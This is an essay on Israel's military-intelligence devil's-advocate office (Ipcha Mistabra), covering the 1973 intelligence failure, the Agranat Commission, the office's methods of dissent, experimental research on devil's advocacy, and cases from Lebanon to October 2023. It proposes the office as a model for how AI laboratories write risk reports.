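# Israel's Ipcha Mistabra devil's-advocate office as a model for dissent in AI laboratories

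## Why Israel set up an office to argue against its own intelligence assessments

*Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite appears to be true", is the popular name of a small office in Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate, or Aman. Its formal name is the Review Department (Hebrew: *Makhleket HaBakara*, also translated as control or supervision department). Aman's Research Division writes Israel's national intelligence assessment, and the Review Department argues against its conclusions. Israel set up the office in response to the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked after Israel's intelligence chiefs had rated war improbable.

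The idea has drawn interest outside intelligence. In *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate", Maarachot, 2023), a history of the office, David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza cite a newspaper's call for a similar unit in Israel's Finance Ministry. An AI laboratory faces a version of the same problem when it writes a risk report, an account of how dangerous it judges its models to be and why. The people who make that judgement work for the organisation whose plans depend on the result.

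### The Concept and the surprise of October 1973

Before the war, Aman's analysts held two beliefs that Israelis came to call the Concept. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its main airfields. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. Because Egypt lacked that air power, Aman expected no war on either front. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry led by Israel's Supreme Court president, Shimon Agranat, concluded that the Concept had in practice become obsolete before the war and that the analysts had clung to it anyway.

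The belief was hard to dislodge because analysts could interpret almost any new evidence to fit it. In the days before the war, Egypt and Syria massed forces along the front lines. The scale and direction of these deployments were unprecedented, but Aman took Syria's to be defensive and Egypt's to be an exercise like earlier ones. On Friday 5 October the analysts' confidence began to waver, yet their summary still put the probability of war at "low" and even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning, on Yom Kippur, the head of Aman, Major General Eli Zeira, warned that war would begin at 18.00, but it began at about 14.00.

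The commission found a second error besides the Concept. Zeira had assured the army that he could always warn of an all-out attack early enough for an orderly call-up of the reserves, and the army built its defence plans on that assurance. As a result, it had no detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone against a surprise attack. The commission saw no grounds for such an absolute promise. A wrong estimate of Egypt's intentions would have done less damage if the generals had not also believed that Aman would notice its mistake in time.

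Some of the failure had little to do with interpretation. Israel had planted listening devices on the Egyptian side of the Suez Canal. According to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, Zeira refused to activate them and let his superiors believe that they were working and picking up nothing. Amos Gilboa (2015), in *ידיעת זהב מודיעינית שהוחמצה* ("A Missed 'Golden' Piece of Intelligence"), describes a report of 5 October, 22 hours before the war, that Aman failed to use. Gilboa, a former head of the Research Division, considers that episode more instructive than the one involving the devices, though far fewer people know about it. An office that can challenge interpretations such as the Concept can do much less about a chief who misleads others about what he is collecting.

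Some people in Israeli intelligence read the signs differently. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, the order-of-battle intelligence officer of Southern Command, which faced Egypt, was responsible for tracking the Egyptian army's units. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* recounts that on 1 and 3 October he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, papers that pointed to Egyptian preparations for war and contradicted the explanation that Egypt was holding an exercise. By the usual account, Gedalia kept them out of the reports that Southern Command sent up, so Siman-Tov's argument did not reach the people who wrote the national assessment. The government did not heed even a correct warning from Zvi Zamir, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence agency, the Mossad, according to Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning*.

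### What the Agranat Commission asked for

On the night of 7 October 1973, a day after the war began, the minister Natan Peled asked in cabinet why the army had called up the reserves so late, according to the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*. The government set up the Agranat Commission that November. The commission's interim report, published in April 1974, called for removing four intelligence officers: Zeira, his assistant for research Brigadier General Arye Shalev, the head of the Egyptian desk Yona Bendman, and Gedalia. It also recommended ending the appointment of the Chief of Staff, David Elazar.

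Shalev's case bears most directly on the office that came later. He testified that he had treated the Concept flexibly and had been ready to reassess its validity from time to time. The Agranat Commission compared this testimony with his department's documents and his statements in discussions, and found that his evaluations had never left the framework of the Concept. Shalev may well have been sincere. An analyst can believe that he is keeping a question open while everything he writes treats it as closed, and it is hard for him to notice this himself. Zeira presented a different problem. He had held his post for only a year and had inherited the Concept, but the commission described him as a very self-confident officer who was ready to act as the final arbiter of intelligence matters in Israel.

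Behind the individuals lay a monopoly. For many years Aman had been the only body in the country that evaluated intelligence, so the Chief of Staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet all received one and the same assessment. Roll lists four remedies that the commission proposed:

- an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, from outside the military;
- a stronger research unit in the Foreign Ministry, responsible for political and diplomatic analysis;
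- a narrower role for Aman's own research, confined to military matters;
- an analysis unit in the Mossad.

Every item on the list either takes work away from Aman or gives it a rival, and the list does not include a devil's-advocate office inside Aman.

Published accounts disagree about where the office came from. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* attributes it to a recommendation of the commission. In the Maarachot history, Sternberg and his co-authors describe it more loosely as a result of the war and of Israel's implementation of the commission's conclusions. Roll's list is the most specific evidence of the three, and it suggests that Aman devised the office itself in response to a broader demand for more than one opinion. This answer is only probable, because the commonly circulated English version of the interim report lacks the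 commission's detailed recommendations on intelligence. Anyone who needs certainty can read the Hebrew original. The IDF and Defense Establishment Archive does not publish the interim report online, so its *The "Agranat Commission" Report* directs readers to the archive's reading room.

### The three remedies

According to the Maarachot history, three changes followed the war. Aman gained the Review Department. Aman's analysts also gained a way to file a differing opinion, a document setting out their disagreement with the official assessment. Other agencies built up their own research bodies, an arrangement Israelis call research pluralism.

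Each change addressed a different part of the 1973 failure. The differing opinion, which would have suited Siman-Tov, allows authentic dissent, in which people argue a view they hold. It helps only if somebody in the organisation already disagrees and is willing to put that in writing. The Review Department can also supply assigned dissent, in which someone is told to argue the other side. Its best-known product is the Ipcha paper, a formal document that argues the reverse of the prevailing assessment whether or not its author believes the argument, so it can appear even when every analyst agrees. Research pluralism addressed the monopoly by giving ministers a second assessment from people who did not answer to the head of Aman.

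Pluralism was the most ambitious of the three and made slow progress. The Foreign Ministry set up a research and planning department. But five years after the war, Yitzhak Nebenzahl, the State Comptroller and a former member of the commission, examined the army's conduct of an operation in Lebanon. According to Jewish Virtual Library, he concluded that conditions had not changed since 1973. By the end of the century, Aman, the Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the Shin Bet (the domestic security service) all had research units. The State Comptroller of Israel's *היבטים על יחסי הגומלין שבין גופי המחקר שבקהילת המודיעין* (1999), an audit of relations between these units, found that nobody had defined the division of labour among them clearly enough.

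Zamir blamed the inertia on Aman's refusal to change and on politics. By his account, as Roll summarises it, the ministers Shimon Peres and Yigal Allon did not want Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin to gain the powers over intelligence that the reforms would have given him, and Rabin did not think the matter worth a quarrel. Roll himself concludes that Israel achieved partial pluralism while Aman remained dominant. Aman could create the Review Department without giving up any authority, which probably helps to explain why the department took hold when larger reforms stalled.

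### The office's mandate, position and staff

The office's historians date the review function to 1974, and the archive papers listed in the bibliography of the Maarachot history suggest that it began inside the body it was meant to criticise. A paper from November 1975, "Review in the Research Department", sums up the first year, and a March 1979 paper on review work came from the office of Aman's assistant head for research. The office of the head of Aman did not issue an order of the day establishing a Review Department until 12 March 1984. If the titles are a fair guide, the reviewers worked for about ten years under the officer whose analysts they reviewed. The boundary remained contentious after the change, judging by a 1987 paper by Ephraim Kam on the blurring of the line between research and review.

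The Review Department's task is to point out the exception and give warning, according to the Maarachot history by Sternberg and his co-authors, rather than to be right more often than the Research Division. They observe that if the department were judged on accuracy and did better, it would make sense to replace the whole research apparatus with it, small as it is. Eyal Pascovich, in an abstract that Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence* reproduces, writes that such a mechanism aims to encourage doubt among both the people who write assessments and those who make decisions. Some heads of the department wanted to extend its work to operations, intelligence collection and the building of forces, but they struggled to establish the legitimacy and expertise to do so, and the work stayed close to research.

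The historians also argue for a standing office rather than relying on training every analyst to think critically. They write that people protect their egos and researchers stake their identity on their intellect, so it is unrealistic to expect a person or group to find their own blind spots unaided. Shalev's testimony is a fair example. The historians also report that many people, including heads of research bodies, doubt the office's value.

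Public sources give no headcount for the office, but the historians call it too small to write on every subject or keep up with the pace of events. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) describes reforms in which Aman arranged its analysts into nine teams, each covering a whole arena of conflict instead of a single country. The office has to choose which of these teams' assessments to challenge.

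Two of the department's heads, Sternberg and Ran Peled, were colonels. Brigadier generals have led the Research Division, and a major general leads Aman. The reviewer was therefore one rank below the officer whose conclusions he argued against, and his standing depended heavily on the major general above them both. The head of the department has dealt directly with the head of Aman. The Maarachot history cites a working meeting between them in November 2007 and a letter from one to the other in May 2011. Kobi Michael, who reviewed the book in *Intelligence Supervision* (2024) for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, reports its finding that the office was more effective when the head of Aman trusted the head of the department. No statute appears to protect the office. Its historians ask whether it should have a legal basis and whether it should move to the national level.

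In principle, the reviewers have broad access to intelligence material. When they write an independent assessment, they work from the same intelligence as the Research Division, and according to the guidance in the Maarachot history, they should know it nearly as well as the responsible analysts do. Their access to discussions is less secure. Much of an assessment takes shape in meetings at the level of branches, regional desks and the division's leadership. A reviewer who antagonises the analysts may lose his place in those meetings and miss what people said and did, even if he has every document.

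Tamir Hayman, who headed Aman from 2018 to 2021, later decided to make the office a civilian body, according to Michael's INSS review. Michael does not explain why or on what terms, so the civilian head's grade, the share of civilians on the staff and any change in the reporting line remain unclear. A civilian would at least have no military promotion at stake when he contradicts a general. The published accounts also omit the office's staff size, its budget and a complete list of its papers. Sternberg and his two colleagues worked from internal documents, some of which are still classified and do not appear in the book, so outsiders can check only part of their account. All three are also insiders. Sternberg ran the department, David Siman-Tov (not the lieutenant of 1973) served in Aman, and Matza ran a review department in the Shin Bet.

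### The "tenth man rule"

Many people know the office for a rule it does not have: when nine Israeli advisers agree, the tenth must disagree and investigate the opposite case, however far-fetched. The Maarachot history traces this to the zombie film *World War Z* (2013), in which a Mossad man explains that Israel was ready for the epidemic because its national security council of ten advisers works this way. The history also connects the idea to a maxim of the American investor John Templeton, who advised trusting ten engineers who agree on how to build a bridge, or ten doctors who agree on a diagnosis, but staying away from a share that ten analysts call cheap.

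They cite no Aman order or procedure containing such a rule. No such rule appears in the Agranat Commission's published conclusions or in Roll's list of its recommendations, and no title among the Aman papers in the history's bibliography suggests one.

The film's rule differs from the Israeli practice in ways that matter to anyone who wants to copy it. The rule applies only when everyone else agrees, and it requires a member of the same group to argue against colleagues he will sit with again the next day. Aman's reviewers are a separate staff whose regular job is to dissent. They can challenge an assessment on which the analysts are already divided, and they can do it in writing after weeks with the evidence.

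## How a dissenting assessment is written, delivered and answered

Aman's reviewers have no fixed manual. Many heads of the Review Department wrote guidance, lectured and published articles on how to do the work, and each partly described his own style. In the Maarachot history, Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza condense this material into a few steps. A reviewer first states the claim he wants to challenge. He then decides whether to test the evidence or the framework behind it, what stance to take towards the claim, and how to deliver the result.

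Reviewers have checked assumptions, drawn analogies, compared competing hypotheses and sketched possible futures, all ordinary techniques that any analyst in the Research Division could use. The historians think the three decisions set the reviewers' work apart.

### Stating the ruling claim

Every Ipcha paper has to start with a "*mistabra* paragraph", a concise statement of the reasoning that currently prevails in Aman or its Research Division. The historians concluded from interviews with former heads of the department that this starting point matters more than anything else in a review. The paragraph is often hard to write because analysts tend to hedge their conclusions or run several arguments together.

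The Maarachot history gives the example of an assessment that "the likelihood of war has risen" because of the risk of miscalculation. A reader cannot tell from "risen" how likely the analysts think war is. The reference to miscalculation also shifts part of the responsibility to Israel, since the outcome now depends on what Israel does. If war breaks out, the analysts can say they reported a higher likelihood. If it does not, they can say they never called war probable, or that their warning changed Israel's behaviour and so prevented it. No outcome can refute this assessment or the opposite one, that "the likelihood of war has fallen".

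Analysts write vaguely out of caution, because the subject is complicated, or because they fear being wrong. The assessment of 5 October 1973 could at least be challenged, because the analysts committed themselves to specific levels of probability, "low" and "lower than low".

Reviewers find the ruling claim in one of three ways. It may already be explicit, either in a text such as a situation assessment or a plan, or in a specific question a decision-maker puts to the department. If not, the reviewers can reconstruct it from presentations, meeting summaries and conversations. They can also take it from outside sources such as newspapers, academics or foreign diplomats, whose arguments sometimes match what people in Aman think but have not written down. A reconstructed claim is the riskiest to attack, because the analysts can reply that they never held it. The historians therefore speak of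 validating the argument as well as distilling it. The simplest way to validate it would be to ask the responsible analysts to accept the wording before the reviewers write anything else.

### Testing the evidence or the framework

A reviewer who tests the evidence assumes that the question has a factual answer. The standard example is a list of signs that a state has decided to attack. Such a state must mass infantry, armour and aircraft, bring up fuel, food and medical supplies, open routes, prepare public opinion and perhaps obtain a great power's consent. The reviewer can check which signs are present and how the analysts explained each one.

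Yossi Ben-Ari, a former senior officer in Aman, worked in this way during the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000. Israeli intelligence was divided over whether Yasser Arafat had planned and directed the violence or had been dragged along by events. Ben-Ari shut himself in a room for about a month and went through all the intelligence, looking for proof that Arafat had ordered attacks or started the uprising. He found none and concluded that Aman's leaders were wrong to call Arafat its instigator. The historians do not say whether he was right, but they note that his method had a weakness, since Israel might have failed to collect the proof.

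Testing the framework means asking whether the ideas that organise the evidence are sound. This approach became more accepted in the Israeli army in the early 2000s, when critics argued that intelligence officers interpret events through their own side's understanding rather than observing them neutrally, as if studying nature. The critics also argued that an officer's job includes showing decision-makers how they could change the situation.

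The historians decline to rank the two approaches and say the choice depends on the context. But the failure of 1973 shows why the choice matters. A reviewer who questioned each Egyptian deployment would have been told that it was part of an exercise. To get past that answer, he would have had to ask whether Egypt needed long-range air power before it could go to war.

### Four stances towards the ruling claim

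The reviewer next decides how his argument will relate to the prevailing one. The Maarachot history distinguishes four stances, which it adapts from a 2017 article by two of the department's officers.

| Stance | Relation to the ruling claim | Product | Direction of reasoning | Main strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reversal (the Ipcha paper) | Argues the opposite | A complete thesis | From a general idea to the details | Creativity and imagination |
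| Shadow assessment | Runs parallel and may agree | A complete thesis | From the details to a general conclusion | Rigour |
| Alternative thinking | Takes a different line, neither parallel nor opposite | A complete thesis | From a general idea to the details | Creativity and imagination |
| Peer review | Examines the existing argument | A list of observations | From the details to a general conclusion | Rigour |

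The historians illustrate full reversal with the assessment that "Hamas does not intend to start a round of fighting this summer". The reviewer changes this to "Hamas intends to start a round of fighting this summer". He collects every observation, assumption and argument that supports the new sentence and leaves out whatever contradicts it. He might set out what Hamas would gain by fighting and reinterpret training exercises and weapons movements that the analysts had treated as routine. Decision-makers receive two complete cases and weigh them as a judge weighs the arguments of two lawyers.

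Such a one-sided document would mislead anyone who read it alone, so it makes sense only alongside the ruling assessment. Despite the document's tone, the reviewer does not need to persuade Aman's leaders that Hamas will attack. According to the Maarachot history, if they find the reversed thesis merely reasonable, they already have a problem with the ruling assessment and should examine it again.

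Fully reversing a claim can leave out possibilities that the original also left out. In the Hamas example, the original claim and its reversal both concern what Hamas intends and what will happen this summer. Neither covers fighting that breaks out through an escalation nobody planned, or an attack that Hamas is preparing for the following year.

A reviewer who used alternative thinking could raise those possibilities. His task is to find the analysts' blind spots by asking questions they have not asked. Some blind spots involve things the organisation already knows but has never put together, and others involve information it has not yet noticed it lacks.

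For a shadow assessment, the reviewer would read all the intelligence on Hamas, including the evidence against an attack, and give his honest opinion. If he agreed with the Research Division, decision-makers could be more confident. If he disagreed, they could concentrate on where the two opinions differed. A peer reviewer would assess the analysts' argument without offering a rival forecast. He would list its strengths, weaknesses and unclear points, such as whether the evidence concerns Hamas's intentions or only its present readiness. The historians note that organisations often call this last approach a red team, although the term often refers elsewhere to attacking a plan or a computer system rather than a conclusion.

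### Assigned and authentic dissent in experiments

An Ipcha paper argues a dissent that was assigned, while a shadow assessment gives the reviewers' own opinion. James Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (2023) describes an American attempt to set up a similar devil's-advocate mechanism after the same war, at the request of William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence. When Colby's staff interviewed senior intelligence managers in 1974, some already doubted the value of assigned dissent. They objected that a devil's advocate takes increasingly extreme positions, partly because he and everyone else know that he is playing a role. The attempt ended without a decision to create the mechanism.

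Management researchers have since tested parts of this objection in experiments, but they use different terms from Aman's. They call it "devil's advocacy" when a critic attacks a plan without proposing another, and "dialectical inquiry" when the critic builds a counter-plan on opposite assumptions. An Ipcha paper is closer to dialectical inquiry, although people often call it the work of a devil's advocate. The devil's advocate in the experiments is closer to Aman's peer reviewer.

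Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had small groups of MBA students work on a business-strategy problem using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Both forms of structured conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together. This is a serious drawback for an office that has to face the same analysts every week.

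*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) pooled experiments on the two methods and compared each with giving a decision-maker one set of unchallenged expert recommendations. Devil's advocacy improved on that baseline, but the evidence for dialectical inquiry was weaker. These studies support assigned criticism over no criticism. They support a critique of the existing argument more firmly than a full counter-thesis, the form that made the Israeli office famous.

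Assigned dissent may not work as well as genuine dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared student groups that contained a genuine dissenter with groups in which someone played the part, and varied what the group knew about the role-player's own opinion. The genuine dissenter stimulated more and better thinking than any of the role-players, including one whom the group knew to agree with the position he argued. In a companion experiment, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Connell, Rogers and Brown found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

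For *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into groups of three. In some groups all three members had preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one member had preferred a different option. The researchers told some groups of each kind to use devil's advocacy, then measured each group's bias towards seeking information that supported its favourite. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly because it made the groups less confident.

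A later experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), supports the case for real disagreement. It does not replicate the comparison, because nobody in it played an assigned role. In the experiment, 135 groups of three chose among job candidates and could identify the best one only by combining what each member knew. Groups whose members had all first preferred the same wrong candidate almost never chose the right one. Groups whose members had first disagreed did better, even when every member had preferred a wrong candidate.

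These experiments only partly resemble a standing office. The participants briefly discussed a problem using material the researchers had prepared, and had no careers at stake. An Israeli reviewer can spend weeks with the intelligence and write a detailed case, which should make his argument harder to dismiss as a performance. However, his readers may be quicker to dismiss it because they know that dissent is his job. The researchers measured the quality of recommendations, the range of people's thinking and their search for information, but did not test whether a dissenting office makes forecasts more accurate or changes what a government does.

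One episode suggests that senior officers in Aman also consider what the writer of a dissenting paper personally believes. In early 2000 Captain Liat Levi, an analyst in the Research Division, wrote an internal Ipcha paper arguing that Hezbollah would not carry out attacks if Israel withdrew from Lebanon. According to the Maarachot history, the head of Aman asked her what she really thought. She answered that there would be few attacks, but not peace and quiet.

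The experiments therefore give good reason to prefer authentic dissent wherever it exists. If an analyst disagrees with the prevailing assessment, or a reviewer reaches a different conclusion from the same evidence, that person's own argument will probably be more effective than a role-player's. But an intelligence agency can't produce a genuine dissenter whenever it needs one, as the experimenters could, so full reversal still has a use.

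### Delivering the dissent

The last of the three decisions is what to publish, how much, and how. At one extreme, the reviewers confront the analysts. They pick up tips in the corridors, rely on outside experts or retired senior officials, and publish without warning or prior discussion. They aim to shock and annoy people enough to make them doubt. The Maarachot history defends this approach, arguing that analysts work harder when they fear being caught in a mistake.

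When the office is confrontational, it loses access to meetings, which a small office needs to learn what the analysts are thinking. In his INSS review, Michael adds that confrontation can damage personal relations between the two staffs. It also makes the dissent worse. A reviewer who has not discussed his findings with anyone may have missed a fact that the responsible analyst could have given him in five minutes, and the analysts can then use that error to dismiss the rest of the paper.

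At the other extreme, the reviewers cooperate with the analysts. An analyst may invite them to review his work, or they may analyse a question with him or set up a mixed team. They can also send him interim findings for comment and show him their conclusions before publication. Analysts are then less likely to take the criticism personally, and they may adopt some of it while they are still writing. But the larger research staff may win the reviewers over. The reviewers may drift towards familiar answers, or find it awkward to harshly criticise people they have been working with.

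Cooperation also makes the office's influence harder to judge. If an analyst corrects a draft after talking with a reviewer, there may be no written record of the reviewer's part in the change. The historians call such changes a hidden influence. An office that works mainly in this way should keep its own record of what it proposed and what the analysts changed, so that its managers can tell whether it is having any effect.

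The historians recommend a middle course in which reviewers avoid battles of ego but state their opinion clearly and make sure that real disagreements are visible and seriously discussed. Managers will probably prefer gentler challenges. Marchio reports that Colby's staff found the forms of challenge most acceptable to intelligence managers were generally the least likely to have a real impact. Those managers also disagreed about whether a devil's advocate was useful before analysts wrote a paper or once they had a draft.

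The amount and range of criticism matter too. If the reviewers keep attacking one subject, the analysts stop seeing them as objective. If they specialise in one field, people assume they can do nothing else, but if they write about everything, each paper counts for less. Readers also get used to warnings. Yet an office that publishes too little is soon forgotten, and one that spends too long on a single question may produce what the historians call an intellectual curiosity. The historians also warn that the office creates trouble for itself when it writes about subjects its reviewers do not know well enough.

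Choosing subjects is therefore part of the work, and the American managers had a sensible rule for it. A former head of analysis at the CIA told Colby's staff that a formal challenge, if it had any merit, belonged in cases where the less likely outcome would have very serious consequences for the country. A small office following that rule would focus on questions such as surprise attack, where even a well-founded "low" probability may not be reassuring.

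### The 2008 reply procedure

However well a reviewer writes and delivers a paper, the analysts can still ignore it. In 2008, on the instructions of Amos Yadlin, then head of Aman, the Review Department issued a procedure for handling Ipcha papers. As the Maarachot history describes it, each paper obliges the Research Division to do two things:

- send a written reply;
- meet the Review Department to discuss the question, with the head of Aman or the head of the Research Division in the chair.

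Of the department's review papers, only Ipcha papers require a written reply and a meeting with a general. The department writes many dozens of papers a year, and only a few are Ipcha papers. Their rarity gives them more weight and makes the procedure practical. If every review paper required the same response, the analysts would have good reason to treat the exercise as paperwork.

Analysts had sometimes replied to reviewers before 2008, but Yadlin's procedure made replies mandatory. The Maarachot bibliography lists an answer to a review paper from May 1980. It also lists "Proportions", dated 28 October 1984, in which Aman's assistant head for research responded to a warning the reviewers had issued six days earlier. A paper on Ipcha discussions dates from August 1986.

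A written reply is useful even when the analysts reject the dissent. They have to say which evidence they rely on and why the opposite case fails, so they may state the prevailing claim more precisely than in the original assessment. Investigators in a later inquiry can also check the reply. The meeting brings the disagreement to someone with the authority to order a new assessment.

The choice of chair is the weaker part of the design. The head of Aman outranks both sides, but the head of the Research Division would preside over a challenge to his own division's work. The historians mention no deadline for the reply or penalty for not sending one. In 2010, two years after the procedure took effect, the Research Division circulated no reply to an Ipcha paper on Egypt, although the reviewers had asked for one, and the required meeting did not take place.

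## Whether the office was right, and whether anyone changed course

The unanswered Egypt paper of 2010 is one of the few Israeli dissents whose full story is public. Most of the others appear in the same chapter of the Maarachot history, told largely by people who took part in them, including Colonels Shmuel Even and Shlomo Kashi, who each headed the Review Department, and Lieutenant Colonel Victor Israel, a deputy head. The chapter includes a warning that each story is one side's testimony. Readers can check some of this testimony, because the outcomes are public and the Lebanon account also draws on a 2016 book by Amos Gilboa. Eyal Pascovich's 2018 article on the office, in *Intelligence and National Security*, is the natural work to compare with the reviewers' versions.

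### Leaving Lebanon, 1998–2000

In 1998 the Israeli army still held a strip of southern Lebanon, where Hezbollah, the Shiite militia backed by Iran and Syria, was killing Israeli soldiers. Aman believed that if Israel withdrew without Syria's agreement, Hezbollah would pursue it across the border, and Israel would suffer more attacks and casualties than if it stayed.

Even argued the opposite in an Ipcha paper of 27 March 1998, writing that a unilateral withdrawal would significantly reduce attacks on Israel, at least for the next few years. He reasoned mainly from the parties' interests. Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon had wanted Israel out for years and would not risk bringing its army back. The Shiites of the south, whose support Hezbollah needed, expected to rebuild after a long war. Syria could use Hezbollah against Israeli troops in Lebanon at little risk to itself, but attacks inside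 Israel would invite retaliation. In a second Ipcha paper, on 13 May 1999, Even went further, arguing that Hezbollah would not act against Israel's northern border at all after a withdrawal. He believed this thesis, so the papers were authentic dissent, although devil's-advocate papers are usually associated with assigned dissent.

Aman's leaders discussed the papers at a series of meetings but kept their assessment. Kashi, who took over the department in November 1999, repeated the argument in two more papers. His opponents used the lack of supporting intelligence against him. Captain Levi's internal Ipcha paper did not change the assessment either, although the Research Division's leaders considered it seriously. By May 2000 Aman had moved slightly. It now thought Hezbollah was trying to provoke an escalation that would make it harder for Israel to leave, which was close to Kashi's view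 that the group did not want Israel to go.

Prime Minister Ehud Barak's office received the papers more favorably. The historians, relying on updates from Barak's military secretary and his intelligence aide, say the papers helped him in his discussions. But Barak had already told the Chief of Staff that he would leave Lebanon by July 2000, with or without an agreement with Syria. The reviewers gave him arguments he could use with generals who disagreed with him, but they did not change his decision.

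Israel withdrew in late May 2000, and attacks along the border fell. Even's 1998 forecast was right as he had worded it. The 1999 version was too strong, since Hezbollah carried out an abduction at Har Dov in October 2000, continued to attack in that disputed sector, and started a war with another abduction in July 2006. The withdrawal also differed from the one Aman had been assessing, because officials based it on a United Nations resolution, which in the historians' view made it coordinated in practice. Yossi Baidatz, a former head of the Research Division, has nevertheless called the episode the office's greatest success, and his praise carries more weight than the reviewers' own because his division had lost the argument.

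### A letter about a missile, 2003–2006

In April 2003 Kashi lectured to naval intelligence officers on how to start from a hypothesis and then look for evidence. They asked for an example and chose the question of whether Hezbollah had weapons designed to hit Israeli warships. The prevailing view was that it could only fire unguided artillery out to sea. Kashi asked whether Iran had anti-ship weapons, whether it would refuse to supply them, and whether Hezbollah would turn them down. Iran made coastal missiles and had already given Hezbollah rockets with a range of 250 kilometres. The class concluded that Hezbollah could probably get the missiles. Israel had either failed to collect evidence of them or failed to understand evidence already in its files.

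Kashi searched the files himself and found several reports that Hezbollah had coastal missiles. Some pointed to the C-802, a long-range anti-ship missile. The next day he wrote to the navy's intelligence research department, with copies to Aman's research offices. Nobody answered, and he did not write to the navy again. He put the question in a file of unsolved puzzles that he reviewed every month, but found no new information in the next three years.

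On 14 July 2006, two days into the Second Lebanon War, the head of naval intelligence asked his staff whether Hezbollah could threaten the navy's ships. Most said no. That evening a missile hit the warship *Hanit* off Beirut and killed four of the crew. When Kashi mentioned his letter, a search turned up a reply that the naval department had drafted in July 2003 but never sent. The department knew about the reports but saw no logic in Iran giving such a sophisticated missile to a terrorist organisation rather than a state. Kashi could have challenged that assumption if the department had sent the reply.

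Investigators later blamed the loss partly on a lack of intelligence about the missiles, but none of them had interviewed Kashi. He learned of the final presentation by chance, asked to attend, and told the Chief of Staff about the letter. The intelligence part of the inquiry was then redone.

The historians ask whether sending the letter was enough, or whether Kashi should have found out what the navy had done with it. Yadlin, who heard about the letter the morning after the attack, made replies to Ipcha papers mandatory two years later. That rule would not have helped, because Kashi had written an ordinary letter rather than an Ipcha paper.

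### The Syrian reactor, 2006–2007

The Review Department was wrong about Syria's nuclear reactor, and a small group of analysts in the Research Division was right. Aman had long considered the nuclear threat from Syria negligible. In January 2006 Major Y., who headed a nuclear research section, circulated a paper suggesting that Syria was building a reactor near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria. He feared ridicule, so he titled the paper "out of the box", called it material for brainstorming, and included the possibility that Syria had no military nuclear programme. He later said he had presented it as a kind of *ipcha mistabra* to reduce the risk to his reputation. Colleagues still mocked the idea, and the division's northern team, which covered Syria, prepared a presentation whose title suggested that he had dreamed it.

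In November 2006 the reviewers judged that Syria was secretly doing research with possible nuclear uses but was still at an early stage. They based this on how few people were involved and who they were. Within months, evidence showed that Syria was close to completing a plutonium reactor, and Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007.

Major Y. had recommended testing his idea by scanning the Deir ez-Zor area for suspicious buildings near the river, and Aman's imagery analysts picked out the right one in July 2006. His theory still did not become the leading assessment until conclusive evidence arrived. The historians acknowledge that a small office covering every subject can hardly match specialists' knowledge. Specialists can also be wrong. Major Y. admitted that he had misjudged the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Libya.

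### Egypt and Syria, 2010–2012

In 2010 the Research Division expected a regime insider to succeed Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, and considered a military coup or a Muslim Brotherhood takeover unlikely. At Yadlin's request, the reviewers wrote an Ipcha paper dated 25 August 2010. They argued that Egypt's security establishment opposed a hereditary succession and that suppressed public anger would probably erupt when Mubarak died or was near death. The generals could then use the protests to take power.

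The division never gave the required reply, but the officer who headed its Egypt team wanted his analysts to hear the argument. The reviewers presented it to most of them on 17 January 2011. The analysts asked the reviewers what they personally believed. The reviewers agreed with the team that an orderly succession was highly likely, but thought the risk of mass unrest was greater than the team had judged. The revolution began eight days later, and Mubarak fell in February.

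The paper anticipated both mass protest and a military takeover, but its authors expected them at the end of Mubarak's life and did not believe their own main thesis. The history also admits that the office, like the analysts, failed to emphasise the trends undermining governments across the region.

On Syria, the reviewers argued their own view, writing from 28 March 2011, soon after the uprising began, that President Bashar al-Assad's regime would probably survive. They reasoned that Syrians feared chaos and sectarian violence, and that the United States would not act to remove him. In June the Research Division judged it more likely that the regime would fall. By August 2012 it had stopped giving probabilities and instead listed five scenarios, ranging from Assad's survival to the break-up of Syria. The history does not show that the reviewers caused this change.

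Assad stayed in power, with Russian and Iranian help, until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The reviewers' forecast was therefore better for more than a decade, although the historians concede that only some of the reviewers' reasons were right.

### The warnings before 7 October 2023

In September 2023 Aman believed that Hamas, the Islamist movement ruling Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. The head of the Review Department challenged this view four times in the weeks before the attack, according to the Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12. He circulated written notes on 21 and 26 September. He also made his case at Aman's annual strategic assessment on 26 September and at a weekly discussion with the head of Aman the next day.

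He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. The quoted passages do not predict a mass invasion or give a date, scale or method of attack.

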